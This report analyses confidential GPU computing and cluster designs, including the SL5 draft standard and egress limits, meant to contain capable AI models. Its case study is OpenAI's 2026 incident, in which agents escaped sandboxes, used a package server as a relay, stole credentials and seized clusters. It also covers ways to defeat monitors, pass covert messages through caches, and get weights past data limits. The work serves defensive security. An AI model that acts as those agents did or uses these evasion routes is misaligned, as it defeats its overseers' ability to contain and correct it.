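2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor protects this machine's memory with encryption keys that the hypervisor never gets. Intel's version of this feature is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a secret key for their messages.
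4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation report. The broker compares these reports with a list of approved configurations.
5. If they match, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights. The driver encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the GPU and the virtual machine exchange data through a bounce buffer. This is ordinary shared memory that anyone on the host can read, but it holds only encrypted data. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that access controls rather than encryption protect the GPU's memory, so calculations there run at almost normal speed.

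Attestation can't rule out flaws in approved software, so NVIDIA's claim that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure" is too strong.

The design should close some of the routes described in earlier sections. A management controller that reads a server's main memory should get only encrypted data from the virtual machine, and the GPU limits the controller to information about the card's health. Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, though timing leaks remain.

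### What changes with more GPUs

When a model runs on eight GPUs, each usually holds part of the weights. The broker has to check all eight before it releases the key, because a GPU outside confidential mode would expose its part.

The links between the GPUs need encryption too. When a model is serving users, the links mostly carry intermediate results, which can reveal something about users' conversations. In training, GPUs often fetch pieces of the weights from each other, so someone listening to enough links could collect the whole model.

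A large cluster also needs a lot of reports. With one per node and one per GPU, the cluster that pretrained Beam would need

1,536 + 6,144 = 7,680 reports

each time a job started on all of it. At the 0.1% error rate used earlier for firmware checks, about eight reports would fail by mistake, probably on eight different nodes. Organizations already find these checks hard. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations.

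### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, at first for one GPU per virtual machine. It later added a multi-GPU mode, which it supports only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four switches, all assigned to one virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance.

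*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, warns that someone who can intercept this traffic may be able to read or change it. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* conceded that a physical attack could expose the data, but added that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get because the technology is proprietary. The difficulty of getting equipment might stop a curious technician, but it is weak protection against a state.

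Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink, and a virtual machine can use up to eight of these GPUs. This feature reached customers after the GPUs. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA promised it for "an upcoming release", and a user later confirmed that eight B200 GPUs worked with driver version 590.

In a test, Yin and Wang divided a server with eight B300 GPUs between confidential virtual machines. Two of these ran at the same time, and each could see only the two GPUs assigned to it. However, the host's operator controls the program that configures the NVLink switches and the routes it sets, and a customer can't verify either. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, so this gap is probably less serious than Hopper's unencrypted links. A software bug kept Yin and Wang from testing a computation on all eight GPUs.

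The next step is to protect a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them into one protected area. NVIDIA announced the rack in January 2026. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it was in production by June and lists 11 cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Their adoption doesn't show that customers can already turn it on across a whole Rubin rack.

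| System | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected area | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 GPUs | In use |
| Blackwell, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs | In use, with independent speed tests |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | 72 GPUs | In production, but no independent tests found |

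新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an older 72-GPU rack, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. The additions did not include the Vera Rubin NVL72, which could mean that NVIDIA already supported it or did not yet support it.

The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a developer runs a whole rented server itself and keeps the provider outside the protected area. Frontier developers mostly rent whole servers, so this could matter more to them than the older form for virtual machines. The AI company Cohere plans to use it, but there appear to be no independent tests of it either.

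### The cost in speed

NVIDIA reports that confidential serving on Blackwell reaches up to 98% of normal speed. Two outside studies suggest that this speed is possible but not automatic. Both come from companies that work on confidential computing and so have some interest in a good result.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes tests on one server with eight B200s. After tuning, a large model lost about 1.5% of its serving speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Without the tuning, standard serving software could lose 30% to 40% of its speed. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers, because GPUs exchange so much encrypted data during training.

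Yin and Wang found losses of 13% to 27% in most of their serving tests on the B300. The main cause was the path between the processor and the GPU, where transfers wait for each other and each has a fixed setup time. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Loading a model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the usual software and 8.4 seconds with a loader written for this path. The slower loading would be a nuisance in a large cluster, where replacement nodes have to load weights after every failure.

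NVIDIA advertises near-normal speed and no changes to customers' code. These studies suggest that customers can't always have both, at least until the standard serving software improves.

Neither study measured a job that ran across several servers, where the cost could be much higher. On the B200 server, confidential mode blocked direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. Data for another server had to go through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 GB per second per GPU. Each of Beam's GPUs had a 50 GB per second network connection, so this path could fill only

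10 / 50 = 20%

of it. Yin and Wang moved up to 34 GB per second into a GPU by running many processes at once, so better software could narrow the gap. A standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but both the server and the devices have to support it, and neither study tested a system that used it.

Traffic between servers also needs its own encryption. In the B200 study, one processor core could encrypt about 13.9 GB per second, which lowers the earlier rough estimate from ten cores per GPU to about four. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. If a network card does the encrypting, the developer also has to trust the card, which handles the data before it is encrypted.

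### TEE.fail and physical access

NVIDIA's design covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the basic protection should, for example, stop devices that tap the connection between a processor and its memory.

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix used such a device to break the protection in Intel and AMD processors. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, placed cheap, off-the-shelf electronics between a server's processor and its memory. According to SC Media, it exploited the fact that the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data can produce the same encrypted result again. An observer can learn from the repetitions. (NVIDIA's encryption between the processor and GPU avoids this by changing one of its inputs with every message.)

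The researchers recovered secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including keys that sign attestations, without needing to break the GPU. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys could let someone run AI workloads without the protections that NVIDIA's confidential computing is supposed to provide. In the steps above, the broker would accept a false attestation report and send the key for the weights to a machine whose operator could read everything.

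The team drafting SL5, a security standard meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations, makes the same point more generally, objecting that a GPU's isolation still depends on the host processor's protections. NVIDIA's white paper supports this, since it requires a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP. The objection is strong because better encryption inside the GPU would not stop a thief from reading the weights in the virtual machine before they reached the GPU.

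Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the problem. They regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products promise to stop. That is a reasonable limit for a chip maker to state, but it excludes such attacks by a cloud company's technicians, who can open the servers and are among the people confidential computing is supposed to guard against.

If every node receives the key to the weights, a thief needs access to only one poorly guarded node, so adding servers increases the risk of theft. The broker can refuse any machine that isn't on a list of known servers, but the developer still needs locks, cameras and inspections for every server on the list. TEE.fail requires installing a device on a memory bus, which a model acting only through its tools can't do, so the attack matters mainly for theft by people.

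### Why protecting a workload does not contain it

If OpenAI had put every sandbox in a confidential virtual machine before May 2026, the agents would still have had permission to use the package server, and the server would still have had internet access. Attestation would have passed because each sandbox started with the software OpenAI had approved. The hypervisor would have separated the agents from the host, as it does with an ordinary virtual machine.

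Confidential computing would help more if it protected the weights. If the node that agents took over on July 19 had held a model's weights in a protected virtual machine, the agents should have found only encrypted data in that machine's memory. This protection would be a useful second barrier after a sandbox fails.

An agent with stolen access could still get around this protection. The agents also gained administrator control of clusters at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Schambach, Le and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnclaveX* that Kubernetes administrators can still reach the contents of confidential virtual machines. An agent with an account that the key broker trusts might not need to attack the encryption.

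According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that covered NVIDIA's March 2026 design, NVIDIA recognizes that model owners fear administrators will take their weights, and that infrastructure operators can't be sure customers' workloads are free of malicious code. Encrypting the workload addresses the owners' concern but can worsen the operators'.

Confidential computing works by hiding what the workload is doing. NVIDIA's GPUs will help run Apple's AI services on Google Cloud, and NVIDIA promises that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. That is good for privacy, but it also makes a misbehaving model harder to catch from outside, because the host can't inspect the workload's memory and the GPU's performance counters are off.

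Some monitoring still works. The operator can inspect shared servers and can watch network traffic, the source of the ROME team's warning, because that traffic has to leave the protected machine.

The operator can also still turn the machine off. NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its protections because a hypervisor can always cut a virtual machine's power or network connection. This helps containment. As Sutskever's warning about takeovers might suggest, escaped agents could run copies of themselves in confidential virtual machines at a neocloud. The provider might be unable to see what the copies were doing but could shut them down. The shutdown would destroy the encryption keys, so investigators could not recover the memory afterwards.

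### What an attested monitor could add

Supporters of confidential computing can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that attestation can show that a machine started with a particular monitor or network restriction, as well as a particular operating system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists restricted input and output channels among the usual elements of confidential computing for AI, alongside attestation and encrypted memory.

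A developer could include the monitor in the software that attestation measures and configure the key broker to accept only that version. If someone removed the monitor before startup, the attestation report would no longer match and the weights would stay encrypted. A badly configured node without the monitor would therefore be unable to run the model, whereas an ordinary monitor can be missing from a node without anyone noticing.

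This could also help an outsider who doesn't trust the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes that a developer could prove facts about a workload to a regulator without revealing the model's design, training data or weights. It concludes that the method still needs research before regulators can rely on it. One of its reasons, that confidential computing doesn't support several GPUs, is out of date. But the tests on eight GPUs are weak evidence about a training run on thousands.

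The monitor also has to keep working after startup. If it runs in the same virtual machine as the model's code, an agent with root access there may be able to turn it off after the broker has released the key. It is safer to run the monitor and enforce the network rules on a separate attested machine that is the sandbox's only route out, because the agent then has to break into that machine from outside.

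Even then, that machine's approved software could have a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package server.

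## Designs for a cluster that can contain a capable model

After its models escaped through a shared package server, OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment on the assumption that any single program, service or node might fail. The new design mainly has to contain models already inside it. SL5, a draft security standard for AI developers, goes further and calls for disconnecting the whole network from the outside world, but its main purpose is to keep out the most capable nation-states.

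### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI made its most drastic changes in an emergency. On July 20, 2026, it required every sandbox in this environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. It deleted private network links to WebCache, the service that fetched web pages, and later removed Artifactory, the package server, from the sandboxes. It also moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and deleted the copies in their original locations.

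By August 26, OpenAI was turning this lockdown into a permanent design. Its technical report lists the design under "Changes made", but the wording shows that many of the changes were unfinished.

| Part | In force by August 2026 | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | High-risk and untrusted code must run in virtual machines | More sensors on the nodes underneath |
| Internet access | High-risk work has no direct or transitive access | Narrower access for other research |
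| Shared services | Sandboxes can't use Artifactory | Isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services |
| Security testing | Assessments by existing security teams | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| Shutdown | Staff on call can end an experiment | One tool to stop all runs of a given type, and an automatic stop if nobody answers an alert |

The report gives no completion dates for the unfinished parts.

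Agents running inside a virtual machine could not use a kernel flaw like the one agents used on July 19 to take control of the node unless they also had a flaw in the hypervisor. However, fewer sandboxes fit on a node this way, about a quarter as many at DeepSeek.

Two separate sets of network controls limit where the code can connect, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster. Some evidence suggests this helps. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its container, so it had to go through Artifactory instead. But the second set of controls adds little protection if the same account can change both. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points to OpenAI's systems. The new design therefore includes controls meant to stop a compromised program or service from changing its own network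 boundary.

High-risk work may use only a service that supplies cached web content, and only where a task needs it. Other research may fetch live pages through the same service if OpenAI approves the case. These limits should prevent a repeat of May 26, when agents turned an approved route to the web into a relay. Runs could still pass messages through the cache if one run's requests changed what another could see. A fixed set of pages would avoid this.

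Removing the package server can make some tasks impossible, because each sandbox then has to start with every library its task needs or get it some other way. The agents first started looking for a way out because their tasks were impossible, so a developer that cuts off its sandboxes also has to check that the tasks can be solved offline.

Fast shutdown costs little by comparison. If a false alarm paused a training run for 30 minutes every week, the run would lose

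0.5 / 168 ≈ 0.3%

of its time. The harder part is finding everything that has to stop. In July, OpenAI found one more version of the research model running six days after it believed it had shut them all down.

The transition delayed OpenAI's training and research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Many research workloads were waiting to meet the new security standard. SecurityWeek also links the delays to tests suggesting that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, so the delays were not all due to repairing the old environment.

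### The attacker SL5 has to withstand

SL5 (Security Level 5) is the top of the scale that RAND set out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which also maps 38 ways to attack an AI developer. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker or operation: amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at level 2, organized criminals and insiders at level 3, leading states' routine operations at level 4, and those states' top-priority operations at level 5.

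*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the top security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that a state has built up over decades.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers' current best practices fall short of level 5 and will probably still fall short when AI can automate AI research. The draft predicts that the weights will be most worth stealing at that point.

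Security staff from several AI developers contributed to the draft, though the draft says that this doesn't mean they endorse it.

### Zones and air gaps

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside. All of its equipment must be in Red Zones, which are rooms or buildings built to US government standards for secret material. Areas with no network path to the protected information are called Black Zones.

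Inside the SL5 network, the weights are kept in more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Only systems that need the weights, such as those for training and inference, belong there. Every program must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run in an enclave, and engineers can't write or try out code there interactively. Experiments that a model writes run in confined machines outside the enclaves but inside the air-gapped network.

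| | OpenAI's environment | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | A capable model already inside | A state's top-priority operation |
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, limited for the rest | None |
| Model-written code | In virtual machines | In confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves |
| Protection against copying weights | Restricted access and alerts on unusual traffic | Isolated enclaves and a hardware limit on outgoing data |
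| Status in 2026 | Partly built | First draft |

If the agents that escaped in July had been on an SL5 network, they could not have reached the internet through a package server, because the server would have had no connection either. They could still have used the server as a message board or attacked other research systems on the same network. Thiergart and colleagues recognize misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to it. OpenAI's plan does more about communication between runs, which the company intends to treat as a reason to escalate an incident.

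An air gap slows almost everything that depends on outside data. New datasets and code have to wait in a physically separate staging area while software screens them for hidden attacks and people review what it flags. According to the draft, current screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Security updates also come from outside, so known flaws may stay unpatched longer than on a connected cluster.

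SL5 also bans wireless devices from Red Zones and requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Reflection AI drew its sandboxes from more than 20 clusters in two clouds. Under SL5, it would have had to move all of them into Red Zones.

Even then, the air gap doesn't guarantee containment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks a level 5 developer has to expect. People still bring drives and equipment across the gap, and any of these could carry an attack in or data out.

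The same list includes less secure copies of sensitive data, which could be a problem for any developer that sells access to its best model. The SL5 network covers development, training and internal use, and has no connection to customers. To serve customers, the developer would need another copy of the weights outside that network, which a thief would probably target instead. The draft predicts that a growing share of the best models' value will come from internal research, which would make it easier to keep those models off the market.

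### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if every other protection fails. Suppose the limit is 10 GB a day and the weights take up 2 TB. Copying them out would take

2,000 GB / 10 GB per day = 200 days

During that time the operator might notice the theft, and the model might lose much of its value as better ones came out. But 10 GB a day is about 116,000 bytes per second, enough to send a page of text in 0.03 seconds.

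| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits each | 2 TB | 200 days |
| The same model at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 50 days |
| A 100-billion-parameter imitation at 4 bits each | 50 GB | 5 days |
| A million pages of research notes | 3 GB | 7 hours |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a millisecond |

The limit therefore protects the weights only because they are so large. It does almost nothing to stop passwords, research secrets or messages to other agents from getting out.

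Compression weakens the limit. Reducing the weights to 4 bits loses some precision, but Reflection AI tested Beam in roughly that form, so a thief would probably accept the loss. The operator would have to lower the limit to 2.5 GB a day for copying the 4-bit version out to take 200 days as well. A thief inside the enclave could also train a smaller model to imitate the original and steal that instead. The smaller model would be less capable, and training it would take a lot of computing power, which the operator might notice.

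The limit also has to apply to the total across all exits. If ten exits each allow 10 GB a day, the full weights could leave in 20 days.

Anthropic has limited outgoing data since at least May 2025, when it announced stronger security measures alongside Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and did not publish the figures. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic also said that setting limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. An operator gets this benefit even if the limit is still too high to stop a theft.

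### Traffic that has to leave

A limit works best if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and a busy service can break that assumption. Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions open, each producing 36 tokens per second, and a token is about four bytes of text. It sends

10,000 × 36 × 4 × 86,400 ≈ 124 GB a day

A limit high enough for this traffic would also let the 2 TB of weights out in 16 days. A service with a million sessions would send 12 TB a day, six times the size of the weights.

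The stolen data would still have to share the limit with real replies. If the operator set the limit 10% above normal traffic, a thief who didn't displace any replies could send about 12 GB a day and would need 161 days to finish. Holding the thief to that rate is harder in practice because traffic falls at night, which leaves more room under a fixed limit, so the operator would have to adjust the limit from hour to hour to follow demand.

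Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing replies before they leave the enclave. Many models write out long reasoning that users don't need. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, removing them would cut the 124 GB to about 12 GB. Operators can also compress legitimate traffic and set a lower limit on outgoing data.

Training can run into the limit as well. Under SL5, a model in an enclave would have to send its commands to sandboxes outside. Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks in about four weeks, or roughly 3.6 million a day. A limit of 10 GB a day would allow

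10,000,000,000 / 3,600,000 ≈ 2,800 bytes

per attempt. That is about a page of text, while a model repairing a large program may write many pages. Ten times the limit would allow nine pages but let the weights out in 20 days.

The draft suggests having the protected model send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out. That would save bandwidth and keep the most capable model from running commands directly. But results would suffer if the weaker model couldn't follow the plan, and in reinforcement learning the protected model would get less practice doing the work itself.

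### What SL5 asks of accelerators

SL5 requires accelerators (chips for AI calculations, such as GPUs) that can protect the weights even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not meet this requirement, partly because their isolation depends on the server's main processor.

Under the draft, data would stay encrypted until it reached the accelerator. The accelerator, rather than the server, would control which parts of its memory the server could read. It would run only signed code, encrypt its links to other accelerators, and detect physical tampering.

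Signed code can still be dangerous if it runs in the wrong order. For example, one approved operation might copy weights to another part of the chip's memory, and a second might then output the contents of that part. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defenses. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or developers could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it can't leak data.

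Merging doesn't require new chips, but researchers would have to repeat the verification whenever they changed the merged program. New chip features take years to develop, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, though it cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the main processor out of the trusted part of the system.

### Training at several sites

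SL5 requires each Weight Enclave to fit in a single facility and prohibits network connections between enclaves. The industry, however, is moving toward training models across connected facilities. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together in nearly real time.

At every step of ordinary training, the GPUs combine their gradients, which are the directions in which to adjust the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, one set of 2-byte gradients is 2 TB. Sending it once would use up 200 days of a daily allowance of 10 GB.

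The draft requires larger transfers to go by encrypted drive. It mentions daily exchanges of gradients during reinforcement learning as a speculative option. A run as long as Beam's 21.9-day pretraining would then have about 22 exchanges, whereas ordinary training combines gradients at every step. The draft acknowledges that training across sites may not be feasible under this rule.

Drives also move the risk from the network to people, since one person can carry 2 TB in a pocket. This is one reason SL5 requires two people to authorize important operations on the weights.

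A secure long-distance connection would remove much of the problem. Other parts of the SL5 network may connect sites through two encryption devices from different companies in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this is enough against a state. If it isn't, a developer may have to choose between SL5 and the largest training runs, at least until it can build a single site that is big enough.

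### What NIST's draft adds

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a threat analysis with basic recommendations. It examines threats in AI data centers that NIST's existing security guidance for scientific supercomputers doesn't cover. The draft divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management.

Guo and Tomlinson find that an AI data center's access zone has more to defend than a supercomputer's, because it handles users' requests and exchanges data with outside systems. They also warn that autonomous agents have become "insiders", that operators often can't monitor accelerators well enough, and that one tenant's data may remain in a GPU's memory when the next tenant starts using it. They mainly conclude that AI data center security has no established standards yet.

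The draft recommends checking every request, even those from inside, and having a person approve critical actions such as putting a new model into service. It lists limits on incoming and outgoing data only as an option for some high-security data centers. It leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to other work, although these make up much of SL5.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests that, until a standard exists, operators start from NIST's strictest general set of controls and treat checkpoint storage and management networks as especially sensitive. An operator could do this now, but it would have to work out its own controls for the links between accelerators, because the general controls were not written for them.

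Neither NIST nor the SL5 team says how low the limit on outgoing data should be, so it is hard for an outsider to judge whether an operator that claims to have a limit is protected.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested current models against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, never compromised it.

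GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a true success rate below 78% would produce 12 successes in a row less than 5% of the time.

The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most. A security team that noticed the intrusion and cut the connection within 30 minutes would have stopped even the fastest run, if the alert had come early enough. But OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after the July 19 alert to begin stopping its evaluation.

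Zero Energy is also a company network, not a cluster built to contain a model, so the result is little evidence about whether a model could cross an air gap. But it is a strong reason not to rely on a shared service staying secure just because nobody has planted a flaw in it. Both designs are right to assume that a capable model may take over any service it can reach.

AISI has had to apply this lesson to its own testing. It has published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behavior in one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described how it had made its testing environment more secure and what work remained.

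In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra's reason is that agents will be much more capable in six months and may still be motivated to find holes. Cotra wants developers to agree on minimum standards and to train models that aren't motivated to cheat.

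The argument is strongest against barriers that depend on software having no unknown flaws, such as hypervisors and firewalls. It is weaker against a missing cable or a hardware limit on outgoing data. These don't get easier to overcome as models improve, although the people around them may get easier to fool. The argument also exposes a weakness in SL5's timetable, because a developer that waits for a clear warning and then takes six months to reach level 5 may by then have a much more capable model to contain.

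### How operators could test each guarantee

| Guarantee | Rests on | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code stays in its virtual machine | A hypervisor without exploitable flaws | Fewer sandboxes per node | Let a capable model attack an isolated node |
| Sandboxes can't reach the internet indirectly | No service they can reach has a way out | No live packages or web pages | Give testers control of every shared service |
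| Runs can't exchange messages | No place where one run can write and another can read | No shared caches | Leave marks from one run and search for them from another |
| Staff can stop a run quickly | Early alerts, clear authority and a complete list of runs | Interrupted work after false alarms | Hold unannounced drills and time them |
| Only approved code can use the weights | Careful review and a trustworthy accelerator | No interactive programming | Submit unsigned code and harmful combinations of signed code |
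| Weights can leave only slowly | A hardware limit across all exits | Less room for replies and no fast links between enclaves | Try to send out a large file of random data |
| No network connects to the outside | Physical separation and honest staff | Slow imports and awkward working conditions | Inspect every cable and try to smuggle in a test drive |

If a model attacks a sandbox *n* times and always fails, the operator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3 / *n*, provided that the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. After a thousand failures, that limit is about 0.3%. But for a training run with as many attempts as Beam's, the operator would need to show that fewer than one in 100 million attempts would lead to an escape, which would take about 300 million failed attacks. A more capable model would need a new test.

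Operators can measure how fast data leaves through an exit by sending one large test file through it. The result doesn't depend on how capable the model is, and it becomes outdated only when someone changes the exit's rate limit or adds another exit.

People change a large cluster all the time, and OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap in its defenses, so it wants its own models to keep attacking them. These testers would be about as capable as the models they help contain, but they might also share those models' motives. A model trying to escape might not report every gap it found, so the operator should also use human testers and models from other developers.
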